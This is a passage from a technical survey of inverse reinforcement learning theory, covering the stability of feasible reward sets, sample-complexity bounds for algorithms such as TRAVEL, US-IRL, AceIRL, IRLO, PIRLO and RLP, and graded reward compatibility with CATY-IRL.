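The left-hand side is zero or negative, so z must be at least k. The true dynamics reverse the sign of the right-hand side, and rewards with k well above z are feasible. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli show that the sets are at least 1/4 apart. The actual distance is 1. For example, the reward w = k = 1 and z = −1 is feasible under the true dynamics, and its distance from the nearest reward with z ≥ k is 1.

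If rewards could vary with time, a tiny bonus for waiting at the first step would correct the error. Here the reward is fixed, so the bonus also applies at the second step, when the expert prefers to work. The conflict comes from combining a fixed reward with an expert whose choices change over time. It does not arise in the discounted setting of the 2021 theorem, where both the reward and the expert's policy are the same at every step.

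### Rewards with a required margin

The third example requires the expert's action to beat the alternative by at least β, as the margin methods do. It uses s₀, s₊ and s₋ again, but the agent stays in s₊ or s₋ for the remaining H − 1 steps. Action a₁ leads to s₊ with probability 1/2 + ε, and a₂ does so with probability 1/2. Rewards may depend on actions and steps, and for simplicity the margin applies only at the first step.

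The largest possible gap comes from a reward of 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂, followed by 1 per step in s₊ and −1 per step in s₋. The immediate rewards contribute 2 and the later ones 2ε(H − 1), so the gap is 2 + 2ε(H − 1). Suppose β equals this gap and the learner estimates the probability for a₁ as 1/2. Both actions then have the same expected future reward under the estimate, so the gap can be at most 2 and the estimated set is empty, even though the true set is not.

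The formal definition in the paper also allows exact ties. With ties allowed, the estimated set contains only rewards that tie a₁ with a₂, and it is still at distance 1 from the reward above. If the estimate is 1/2 − ε, the margin is achievable again, but only with −1 in s₊ and 1 in s₋. If ties are not allowed, the two sets are then 2 apart, the greatest possible distance between permitted rewards.

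### How much room a restriction leaves

These examples are worst cases. In each, the restriction leaves almost no reward that makes the expert clearly optimal by the required standard, so a tiny error can change the set completely.

We can make this precise for a deterministic expert. Suppose some permitted reward r* exceeds the required gap by at least σ for every action the expert avoids, and errors in the dynamics change no gap by more than e. A reward in the true set may then fall short of the required gap by up to e under the estimated dynamics. Replacing a fraction e/σ of it with r* makes up the shortfall and changes no entry by more than 2e/σ. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two sets are at most 2e/σ apart. The argument requires only that weighted averages of permitted rewards are also permitted, which is true of state-only rewards, rewards that do not vary with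 time, and rewards with a minimum gap.

In the state-only example, σ is at most ε/2 and e is ε, so the bound is useless. The bound is much tighter in the two-room example. A reward of −1 in L and 1 in R has an action gap of 1 in each room, so an error of 0.01 in the gaps can move the state-only set by at most 0.02. σ plays the same role as the separation in Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee for a single reward. Requiring a margin reduces σ, so a stricter margin makes the set of remaining rewards less stable, although those rewards are more informative.

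When rewards are limited only to the range from −1 to 1, a reward of 1 for each of the expert's actions and −1 for every other action has a gap of 2 everywhere, whatever the dynamics. This is an imitation reward, the kind that transfers worst. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state rules it out, but also removes the guarantee of stability that it provided. The learner can still compute σ under the estimated dynamics and check that it is well above the likely error. If it is not, the data cannot support a reliable estimate of the restricted set.

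## How many samples the set requires

The number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set accurately depends on how the learner collects them and on how many rewards it must get right at once. Theorists began with the most convenient kind of data access, a generative model that returns a next state and an expert action for any state-action pair the learner chooses.

### Sampling every pair equally

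The simplest strategy is to query every state-action pair equally often until the error is small enough. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues analysed this strategy for a learner that samples one environment, the source, and will use the reward in another, the target. The learner already knows the target's dynamics and discount factor γ′. The expert is deterministic, so one query in each state reveals its policy, and the remaining queries are used to estimate the source's dynamics.

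By the error-propagation theorem, a mistake about the dynamics changes a pair's reward by at most γ times the error in a sample average of V at the next state. V is at most R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest permitted reward. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true mean, gives an error of order γR_max/((1 − γ)√N) after N samples. Planning with the reward in the target can multiply the error by 1/(1 − γ′). For Q-values accurate to within ε, each pair therefore needs a number of samples of order

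γ²R_max² / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²),

ignoring logarithms, and the total is SA times this, for S states and A actions. In the two rooms, with γ = γ′ = 0.5, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 400 samples for each of the four pairs. With both discount factors at 0.9, it gives 810,000.

### TRAVEL

Uniform sampling spends as much effort on actions that no sensible agent would take in the target as on actions that matter there. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm, TRAVEL, which chooses where to sample. The user supplies an IRL algorithm that picks one reward from the estimated feasible set, for example by maximising a margin. TRAVEL then works in rounds:

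1. Pick a reward from the current estimated set and find the policies that come within 4ε_k of the best return under it in the target, where ε_k is the current bound on the error.
2. For each possible allocation of the next batch of samples, predict how uncertain the reward of each pair would still be. For each of the policies from step 1, add up this uncertainty, weighted by how often the policy would visit each pair in the target.
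3. Choose the allocation that makes the largest of these totals as small as possible. Collect the samples, and use that total as the next ε_k. Stop when it is at most ε.

The algorithm takes few samples from a state-action pair that only clearly bad policies visit. The user also sets the batch size. Small batches let the algorithm adjust its choices more often but require more rounds of optimisation, while very large batches make it behave much like uniform sampling.

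TRAVEL never needs more samples than the order given for uniform sampling. In the form that Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues gave in their conference slides, the number for each pair is also at most of order

γ²R_max²ε_prev² / ((1 − γ)²Δ(s, a)²ε²),

where ε_prev is the error bound one round before the end. Δ(s, a) is the action gap in the target, under the feasible reward closest to the one that the IRL algorithm picked. This second limit is the smaller one whenever Δ(s, a) exceeds (1 − γ′)ε_prev. In the two rooms, a reward of 1 for being in R has a gap of 0.5 for each wrong action. If ε_prev is 0.2 and the target is the same two rooms, the limit for those actions falls by a factor of 25. The expert's own actions have no gap, so their limit stays the same.

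The number of samples saved depends on which reward the IRL algorithm picks. A degenerate reward has no gaps, so it saves none. The imitation reward has gaps of 1 and would lower the limit by a factor of 100. It therefore takes fewer samples to estimate, but it transfers badly. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that feasible rewards stay feasible in the target.

### Experiments with TRAVEL

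All the experiments in the 2021 paper use rewards that depend only on the state, which rules out the imitation reward. In the first experiment, an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the central square. The obstacle makes the agent bounce back with probability p and lets it through otherwise. The best route to the goal goes through the centre when p is 0 and around it when p is 1.

The learner watched an expert in a grid with p = 0.8 and then acted in grids with p = 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The experiment compared behavioural cloning with TRAVEL, combined with a rule that maximises the smallest action gap, over 200 runs. Cloning did well when the grid was unchanged but worse as the grids became less alike. The recovered reward led to an optimal policy in every grid. This supports inferring a reward, although a tiny grid with a single goal suits a state-only reward with large action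 gaps.

The second experiment compared TRAVEL with uniform sampling on a chain of six states with ten actions, nine of which behave alike. Uniform sampling seemed to do better at first, but TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half as many samples. Most state-action pairs in this chain involve one of those nine actions, so there is a lot of room to reduce the number of samples.

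In the third, the researchers combined TRAVEL with four selection rules on 200 random MDPs. Error fell fastest with the largest-gap rule, maximum entropy IRL, and Abbeel and Ng's method. With the fourth rule, which picked a feasible reward at random, error also fell with more data because the estimated set approached the true one. But it had difficulty getting close to zero, probably because a random feasible reward often has small gaps.

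### A lower bound for the whole set

The 2021 guarantee concerns one target reward from each set. For the stricter Hausdorff criterion, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved that any algorithm with a generative model needs, on some problem, a number of samples of order at least

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

The reward and the dynamics may vary over the H steps, and ε is the permitted error in the entries of the reward. The proof uses two families of hard problems, one for each term in the brackets.

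The log(1/δ) term comes from the difficulty of finding one unusual action. In some state, the expert takes action a₀, which leads to s₊ or s₋ with equal probability, and the agent then stays there. The other actions do the same, except one, a*, which raises the probability of s₊ by a small amount ε′.

Consider rewards of 1 per step in s₊ and −1 per step in s₋. Over the remaining steps, a* yields about 2Hε′ more reward than a₀, so the reward function is feasible only if its immediate reward for a₀ is about 2Hε′ higher than for a*. A learner that mistakes another action for a* applies this correction to the wrong action, and its set is wrong by about Hε′. To keep this error within about ε, the learner must detect differences in probability of about ε/H. Telling a fair coin from one with a bias of ε/H, with at most a δ chance of error, takes about (H²/ε²) log(1/δ) tosses, and the learner has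 to test about A actions.

The S term comes from actions with many possible outcomes. Here a₀ leads to any of about S next states with equal probability. Each other action makes half of those states more likely by a factor of 1 + ε′ and the other half less likely by the same proportion. Almost any mistake about which states an action favours shows up under a feasible reward that is 1 in those states and −1 in the rest. For each action, the learner must therefore classify about S states as more or less likely, and one sample provides only about ε′² of the information needed to classify one state. With ε′ again of order ε/H, each action needs about SH²/ε² samples.

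To complete the proof, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli place a copy of these problems in about S states at about H different steps. Solving one copy doesn't help solve the others, so the totals are multiplied by HS. If the dynamics are the same at every step, even if the reward changes, the learner can pool its samples from all steps. There can then be only one copy per state, and the bound falls by a factor of H, to (H²SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

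### The matching algorithm

The US-IRL algorithm achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, whether or not the dynamics vary with time. In each round it takes one sample from every combination of state, action and step. It then computes how far the estimated transition probabilities could still be from the true ones, and stops when the resulting bound on the Hausdorff distance is at most ε. Choosing samples more cleverly cannot improve the order of the number of samples needed in the worst case, because there may be a hard problem in every state and at every step.

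The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy, and an extension covers the case where it does not. If the expert is deterministic, the learner can find the policy with one query per state and step, which is 1,000 queries for 100 states and ten steps. Nearly all of the samples are needed to learn the dynamics.

### Why covering every reward costs a factor of S

For a single reward chosen before sampling, the learner needs an accurate average of one fixed function V over the next states, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on the number of next states. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst reward, and therefore the worst V, chosen after the samples are drawn. As in the continuity theorem, the relevant error is then H times the sum of the errors in all the transition probabilities.

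Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner samples it 10,000 times. If V is 1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, and the choice of states doesn't depend on the data, the estimated average of V is typically off by about 0.008. If V is instead 1 in every state that came up more often than expected and −1 in every state that came up less often, the errors all add up instead of partly cancelling, and the total is typically about 0.08. The error grows by a factor of ten, which is the square root of the number of states, and reducing it to 0.008 takes 100 times as many samples.

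This explains why the 2021 bound, with only one factor of S, is consistent with a later lower bound that contains S². The two results also define ε differently. An error of ε in the reward can become an error of order Hε in the return, so US-IRL needs on the order of (H⁵SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S) samples to make returns accurate to within ε.

### A worked figure

With 100 states, four actions, ten steps, rewards between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor, H³SA/ε², is 1,000 × 400/0.01 = 4 × 10⁷. The second, log(1/δ) + S, is about 3 + 100 = 103. Their product is about 4 × 10⁹, or about a million samples for each combination of state, action and step. The S term accounts for 97% of this total. If the dynamics do not vary with time, the total is about 4 × 10⁸.

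These figures leave out the constants, which matter a great deal here. The theorem's own lower bound is

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

and it requires at least 12 steps and a δ of at most 1/32, so the example falls just outside its range. With 12 steps and δ = 0.03, it guarantees that some problem needs about 1.5 million samples. US-IRL's stopping rule, worked out for the same numbers, would take nearly 2 trillion. The bounds match in how they grow, up to logarithms, but in this example they still differ by a factor of about a million.

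A lower bound of this kind means that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed on every problem of that size with fewer samples, though a typical problem may need fewer. If each action leads to at most four states, the sum of the errors depends on those four rather than on all 100, and the number of samples required falls to the order of about 3 × 10⁸. In the two rooms, a learner that knows the dynamics are deterministic needs only one query per pair. The bound also does not apply to finding just one feasible reward, since the zero reward is feasible and requires no data.

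### Exploring without a generative model

Lindner and colleagues study a learner that starts each episode in the same state and has to reach other states by acting, just as a robot has to go to a distant room to find out what would happen there. In each state it visits, the learner can see what the expert would do.

In one illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may still prefer the treasure at the end of another path, but advise against that path because it is very hard to travel. The learner can't tell whether this is the case until it has explored the paths that the expert advises against.

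Their algorithm, AceIRL, computes an uncertainty C for the reward of every pair at every step, which shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. The simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, treats C as if it were a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. This sends the learner to places it knows little about, including places it can reach only through a long sequence of actions. It stops when even the most uncertain route adds up to a small enough total. Lindner and colleagues prove that this takes a number of samples of order

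H⁵R_max²SA/ε²,

the same as their bound for uniform sampling with a generative model. In the worst case, then, having to travel does not raise the order of their bound. One factor of H comes from letting the reward vary with the step, and without it the rate agrees with the 2021 result.

The full version changes the greedy rule in two ways. It predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty over the next N_E episodes, instead of heading for wherever the uncertainty is greatest now. It also ignores policies that are clearly poor under the currently selected reward, as TRAVEL does. Finding the exploration policy is then a convex optimisation problem, which the algorithm solves once per round. Its bound is the smaller of the one above and

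H⁴R_max²SAε_prev² / (Δ_min²ε²),

where Δ_min is the smallest action gap. As printed, the minimum includes optimal actions, whose gap is zero, so the second bound is useful only if Δ_min leaves them out. Even then, one close decision anywhere weakens the bound for the whole problem, whereas TRAVEL's bound uses a separate gap for each pair.

AceIRL's formula contains no extra factor of S because its criterion is much weaker than the Hausdorff distance. It requires only that each reward in one set have a partner in the other that leads to nearly the same return from the start. Suppose the learner knows only that the expert moves in L and stays in R. It can choose the imitation reward as the partner for any true reward, since the agent then copies the expert and loses nothing. The zero reward is a feasible partner for any estimated reward, since no policy can lose anything under it. The criterion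 is therefore satisfied even if the learner knows nothing about the dynamics. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) likewise describes estimates that are perfect by this measure but far from the true set.

### Experiments with AceIRL

Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to find a policy with a normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The first two methods use a generative model, and the other three must explore. N_E is 50 in the first two environments and 1 in the rest.

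| Environment | Uniform sampling | TRAVEL | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

Planned exploration helps most where the interesting states are far from the start. In the four-paths and double-chain problems, AceIRL needed 40 to 50% fewer samples than random exploration. The choice of strategy hardly mattered in the small grid or in random MDPs, where any behaviour soon reaches every state.

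The greedy version did worse than random exploration on the four paths. It keeps the same policy for all 50 episodes of a round, even after it has become familiar with the place it was heading for. Raising N_E from 50 to 200 more than doubled the number of samples it needed, to 52,000. The full version plans for the length of the round, and its total rose only to 16,160, though at that setting it was little better than random exploration.

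A generative model also made more difference than the bounds suggest. On the four paths and the double chain, AceIRL needed nearly six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a generative model, although their worst-case bounds are of the same order. The threshold of 0.4 is lenient, but the paper reports similar conclusions for other thresholds.

### Whether the inverse problem is harder

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues asked in 2021 whether IRL is intrinsically harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴ when γ′ = γ, while the best algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative model need only 1/(1 − γ)³. Those algorithms remove a factor of 1/(1 − γ) by tracking how much the value of the next state varies. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues doubted that the same technique would work for IRL, because the learner doesn't know V and samples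 one environment while planning for another.

A fair comparison needs the same kind of access and the same measure of error. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) studied two tasks without a generative model. In the ordinary task, the learner sees the reward while it explores and has to find a policy within ε of the best return. When ε is small, this takes on the order of (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ) episodes. In reward-free exploration, the learner explores first and must then be able to plan well for any reward it is given. Their algorithm for this needs (H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S) episodes.

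In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) state an inverse problem in the same terms. For any given reward, their learner must estimate, to within ε, how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return. They proved lower bounds on the number of exploration episodes needed, and their algorithm matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that the rate of Ménard and colleagues for reward-free exploration is the best possible. The last column uses the numbers from the worked example and omits constants.

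| Task | Order of exploration episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward | (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ) | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| Inverse problem, one reward to test | (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ) | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| Reward-free exploration, any reward | (H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S) | 4.1 × 10⁹ |
| Inverse problem, any reward | (H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S) | 4.1 × 10⁹ |

By this measure, exploring for the inverse problem is no harder than exploring for its ordinary counterpart. To test one reward, the learner has to find the best return that reward allows, which is the ordinary planning problem. To test every reward, it has to solve that problem for each one, as in reward-free exploration. The inverse problem is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning only because it usually involves all rewards at once, which multiplies the number of samples by about 34 in the example. The result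 doesn't establish whether the fourth power in the 2021 bound is necessary, because that bound concerns transfer to a second environment.

Learning from a suboptimal expert need not require more exploration samples either. In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Lazzati and colleagues obtain the same rate for an expert whose suboptimality lies in a known range.

Unlike the ordinary problem, the inverse problem requires data from an expert. In the 2024 analysis, estimating the expert's return under any reward takes up to (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ) recorded trajectories, or about 120 million in the example. Lazzati and colleagues note that an existing result for deterministic experts might reduce this to order SH^(3/2) log(1/δ)/ε², or about a million.

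Learning only which action a deterministic expert takes in each state it visits requires far fewer samples. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that log(S_E/δ)/p_min trajectories are enough to see every such state at least once with probability 1 − δ, where S_E is the number of states the expert can reach and p_min is the probability that a trajectory includes the rarest of them. If the expert can reach all 100 states and the rarest appears in one trajectory in a hundred, about 760 trajectories are enough for δ = 0.05. If the expert's policy is the same at every step, these trajectories reveal the whole policy except in states the expert never reaches.

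## Fixed datasets, large state spaces and graded compatibility

A learner can explore to find out where the actions that the expert avoids would lead. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues point out that exploring is sometimes too dangerous, since it could wreck a helicopter or hurt other road users. The learner then has to work with a fixed dataset, which is called the offline setting.

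The dataset often has two parts, recordings of the expert and recordings of a second agent in the same environment. The second agent may try actions that the expert avoids. If there was no second agent, the recordings of the expert have to serve both purposes.

### Why fixed data do not determine the set

Suppose the only data are recordings of the expert in the two rooms starting in L, moving to R and staying there. The recordings do not show what "stay" does in L or what "move" does in R. Consider a reward of 1 for being in L. If "stay" keeps the agent in L, staying there forever is worth 2 and the expert gets only 1, so the reward is not feasible. But if every action in either room leads to R, all policies are worth 1 from L, and the reward is feasible. The recordings would be the same in both cases, so even unlimited recordings of this expert could not determine whether the reward is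 feasible.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two other sets, which the data can determine. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards feasible under every dynamics consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those feasible under at least one. The true feasible set always lies between the two. Feasibility here requires the expert to be optimal only from its starting state.

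The table shows four rewards for the two rooms, sorted using only the expert's recordings. The second reward gives 1 for being in R and an extra 0.3 for staying in L.

| Reward | Sub-feasible | Truly feasible | Super-feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in R | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 in R, plus 0.3 for staying in L | no | yes | yes |
| 1 in L | no | no | yes |
| 1 for staying in L, nothing else | no | no | no |

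The first reward is feasible whatever the unseen actions do, because the expert reaches the best room in one step and no action could get there faster. The second is feasible in the real rooms, where staying in L forever is worth 0.6 and the expert gets 1. If "stay" also led to R, however, an agent could collect the 0.3 on the way there, so the recordings are not enough to establish that this reward is feasible. The last reward gives 1 for an action the expert passes up, and the expert gets nothing in return, so this reward is infeasible under any dynamics.

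Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest sets that can be determined from this kind of data. The smaller set already contains every reward that is feasible in all the environments that could have produced the data, and the larger set contains only rewards that are feasible in at least one of them. If the second agent tries every action in every state, only one dynamics is consistent with the data, so all three sets are the same.

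Someone who needs a reward that certainly explains the expert can choose one from the smaller of the two sets, and someone who wants to reject a proposed reward can check that it lies outside the larger. Rewards in the larger set but not the smaller remain undecided until there are better data. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using this three-way sorting as a sanity check on the output of other IRL methods, and applied it to recorded highway driving.

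### IRLO and PIRLO

Their first algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets from a finite dataset:

1. From the expert's recordings, list the states it reached at each step and the action it took in each.
2. From the second agent's recordings, list the actions it tried in each state at each step, and estimate where each one leads from the observed fractions.
3. Treat these estimates as exact and everything the second agent never tried as completely unknown, and work out the two sets.

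The algorithm cannot list infinitely many rewards, so in practice its third step tests a given reward. The test works backwards from the final time step, computing the highest and lowest value that each action could have. It assumes that each untried action leads to the best possible next state when computing the highest value, and to the worst when computing the lowest. A reward passes for the smaller set if no alternative action beats the expert's even at the alternative's highest value, and for the larger set if none does at its lowest value. The running time grows as HS²A, which is 400,000 for ten time steps, 100 states and four actions.

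The number of recordings of the second agent that IRLO needs is at most of order

(H³Z log(1/δ)/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

plus enough to see everything that this agent ever does. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the second agent can reach. The error ε is a sum over the steps, and for the combinations the agent can reach, it weights differences in reward by how often the agent visits them. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps, full coverage, δ = 0.05 and an error of 1 in total, or 0.1 per step, this comes to about 10⁹ recordings before constants. The number of expert recordings does not depend on ε, because a deterministic expert reveals its action the first time it visits a state.

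IRLO can be wrong in both directions when data are scarce. Suppose the second agent tried "stay" in L ten times and remained in L every time. IRLO then estimates that "stay" always works, and so includes any bonus for staying in L up to 0.5. But if "stay" actually moves the agent to R 10% of the time, the true limit is 0.45, and IRLO's supposedly certain set contains infeasible rewards. Ten successes in a row would still occur with probability 0.35 in that case.

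The second algorithm, PIRLO, guards against this by considering all dynamics within a margin of error around the estimate. If the margin allows for slipping up to 30% of the time, the smaller set includes bonuses only up to 0.35 and the larger set includes them up to 0.5, with the true limit of 0.45 in between. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, PIRLO's smaller set lies inside the true feasible set and its larger set contains it, for any amount of data. This would also hold if the smaller set were empty and the larger set contained all rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues prove that the two sets converge on the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets as the data grow.

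The guarantee requires checking a reward against every dynamics in the margin, which is generally hard to compute exactly. PIRLO simplifies the check by letting the expert's action and the alternative each have their own dynamics, which shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one. The guarantee also adds a term to the bound on the number of recordings. This term grows as H⁶ and as the inverse of the smallest probability with which the second agent repeats any part of the expert's path.

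### When the expert's recordings are all there is

Many datasets contain only recordings of the expert. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues prove what they call a "bitter lesson". If the expert is deterministic, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might have exactly the same transitions as the expert's. If it did, only the immediate rewards would distinguish the two actions, so a higher immediate reward for the untried action would make the expert suboptimal.

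This restriction excludes every reward under which the expert gives something up now to gain more later. A driver who pays a toll to save time makes this trade, but someone with only recordings of that driver cannot rule out that the free road is just as fast. Lazzati and colleagues note that the restriction brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning and its limitations.

A reward that depends only on the state always meets the condition, but restricting rewards to this form helps little. In the three-room corridor, an expert that starts in room 1 passes through room 2 to reach room 3. Its recordings don't rule out that "left" in room 1 leads straight to room 3. A reward of 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere is therefore not certain to be feasible, although it is the explanation most people would give. The only state rewards certain to be feasible are those for which rooms 2 and 3 are equally good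 and room 1 is no better.

Even a little data about the alternatives can enlarge the sub-feasible set. Once the learner knows that "stay" in L keeps the agent in L, the reward with the bonus of 0.3 is certain to be feasible. More generally, Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the learner knows where one alternative leads from a state on the expert's path, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, then some reward function in the sub-feasible set gives that alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

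### Matching rewards one at a time

Zhao and colleagues study the same kind of dataset but keep the stricter definition of feasibility, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state. To do so, they accept rewards that are approximately right only where the data are good enough.

They start from the explicit formula for a feasible reward and treat it as a function, the *reward mapping*, that turns each choice of values V and penalties ζ into a reward. Estimates of the dynamics and of the expert's actions give an estimated mapping. To compare the true and estimated mappings, they put the same V and ζ into both and take the largest distance between the resulting rewards over all choices of V and ζ. This is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance, which compares each reward with the nearest one in the other set.

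The distance between two rewards also depends on an evaluation policy, which the user chooses. At each step, the distance averages the difference between the policy's values under the two rewards over the states the policy visits, so errors at states it never visits do not count.

The algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), estimates the mapping from the data, then subtracts a margin from every reward to cover the likely error. With high probability, the estimated reward therefore never exceeds the true one, which makes it safe to plan with. Suppose an agent trains on the estimated reward until its estimated return is within ε′ of the best possible, and the expert's estimated return is at most ε below its true return. The agent's true return is at least as high as its estimated return, which is at most ε′ below the expert's estimated return. The agent's true return is therefore at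 most ε + ε′ below the expert's. Without the subtraction, the agent could pursue an overestimated reward in states that the data barely cover and earn almost no true reward.

The amount of data this takes depends on how well the data cover the evaluation policy. For every state, action and step, Zhao and colleagues divide the probability that the evaluation policy is in that state and takes that action by the same probability for the policy that generated the data. The sum of these ratios, divided by HS, must be at most a constant C*. Suppose the agent starts in L, the horizon is three steps, the evaluation policy is the expert's, and the data come from an agent that picks actions at random. The random agent moves in L on the first step with probability 1/2, and stays in R on each later step with probability 1/4. The ratios are 2, 4 and 4, so C* is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the evaluation policy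 does something that the data can never contain, C* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The number of trajectories that RLP needs is at most of order

H⁴SC* log N/ε²

when ε is small. Here log N measures the variety of value functions that the guarantee has to cover. For a finite list, N is at most the length of the list, while for all possible V, log N is of order S. Covering every reward at once again costs a factor of S, as it did with a generative model. If the evaluation policy is the expert's and the rewards are at most 1 in size, H⁴ falls to H³. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² for the case that covers every reward. If there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds therefore grow in the same way with S and C*.

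Apart from log N, the upper bound resembles the known rates for ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is no harder than standard RL in this sense. But the guarantee is mainly about performance. With only the expert's recordings from the two rooms, RLP has no data on "stay" in L, so it subtracts an amount of the order of the whole horizon from the reward for that action. An agent trained on the result will copy the expert, which is sensible in the same rooms. But if "stay" and "move" swap effects, the penalty is still on "stay", so the agent chooses "move" and never leaves L. Zhao and colleagues also prove a transfer guarantee, but it requires the new environment to be similar to the old one in a sense related to C*.

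### One query for every state

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, which is enormous or infinite when the state is a car's position and speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning often handles such problems by assuming a *linear MDP*. In a linear MDP, a known list of d numbers φ(s, a), the features, describes each state-action pair, and both the dynamics and the reward are linear in them:

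p_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h.

The learner does not know μ_h or θ_h. The assumption is strong, but it lets algorithms find good policies with a number of samples that depends on d and not on the number of states.

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the same assumption is not enough for learning the feasible set. Their example has S states, a single step and two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so in every state the reward is some number θ for the first action and 0 for the second. The learner can query the expert's action in any state.

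If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, that state requires θ to be at most 0, and the others require it to be at least 0, so only θ = 0, the zero reward, remains feasible.

To tell these two cases apart, the learner has to find the deviating state or establish that there is none. The answers in other states don't show where it is, so the learner may have to check every state. A learner that is allowed to fail with probability δ still has to query at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of the states. With a million states and δ = 0.05, that is 900,000 queries.

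Linearity does not help because it restricts the dynamics and the reward but not how the expert breaks ties. The deviating expert in the example has to be indifferent between the two actions everywhere, and an indifferent expert may choose either one in any state. The example is an extreme case of a general condition. Lazzati and colleagues prove that only the zero reward is feasible if, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions it passes up in the states it reaches.

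*Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati and colleagues, extends the lower bound to experts whose loss lies in a known range and to another common linear model of the dynamics. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the sample requirement no longer depends on S, and learning the feasible set takes at most on the order of (H⁵d/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) exploration episodes.

Another approach is to assume that the expert behaves similarly in similar states. Lazzati and colleagues show that, besides nearby states having similar features, the features of the expert's chosen actions must vary smoothly from state to state. Otherwise, the expert could act differently in nearby states. Under these conditions, the learner can query a grid of well-spaced states and infer the expert's choices in the others, although the grid must be very fine if different actions have nearly the same features.

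The lower bound shows how fragile exact optimality is as a test. An expert that takes the first action in 999,999 states and the second in one has nearly the same return as an expert that always takes the first. With θ = 1, its return is one millionth lower. This loss excludes the reward from the feasible set, just as a total failure would.

### Grading a reward

The alternative that Lazzati and colleagues propose is to measure the size of the loss. They score a reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under it:

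C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r),

where J*(r) is the best return from the start and J^E(r) is the expert's. They call this score the reward's "(non)compatibility", because a higher score means a worse fit. The feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of exactly zero.

Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a bowl of soup. The expert likes the muffin slightly more than the cake, hates the soup, and takes the muffin. The table lists the true reward, the three alternatives they discuss, and the zero reward.

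| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best, the others equally bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feasible set excludes both the second and third rewards. The score distinguishes them, which is sensible because the second reward is almost right and the third reverses the expert's tastes. But the fourth reward has the same score as the second, although it ranks soup above everything else. We cannot tell from the expert's choice of the muffin how the cake compares with the soup, so a score based only on that choice cannot distinguish these two rewards. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility shares this limitation with the feasible set.

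### CATY-IRL

With a score available, they replace the task of estimating a set with a question about one reward at a time: is its score at most some threshold Δ? Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, answers it in four steps:

1. Explore the environment. If there are many rewards to test, use reward-free exploration, which prepares the learner to plan for any reward. If there are only a few and the states fit in a table, explore separately for each one.
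2. Given a reward, estimate the expert's return by averaging the total reward over its recordings.
3. Estimate the best possible return by planning with the data from the exploration.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and answer yes if the difference is at most the threshold.

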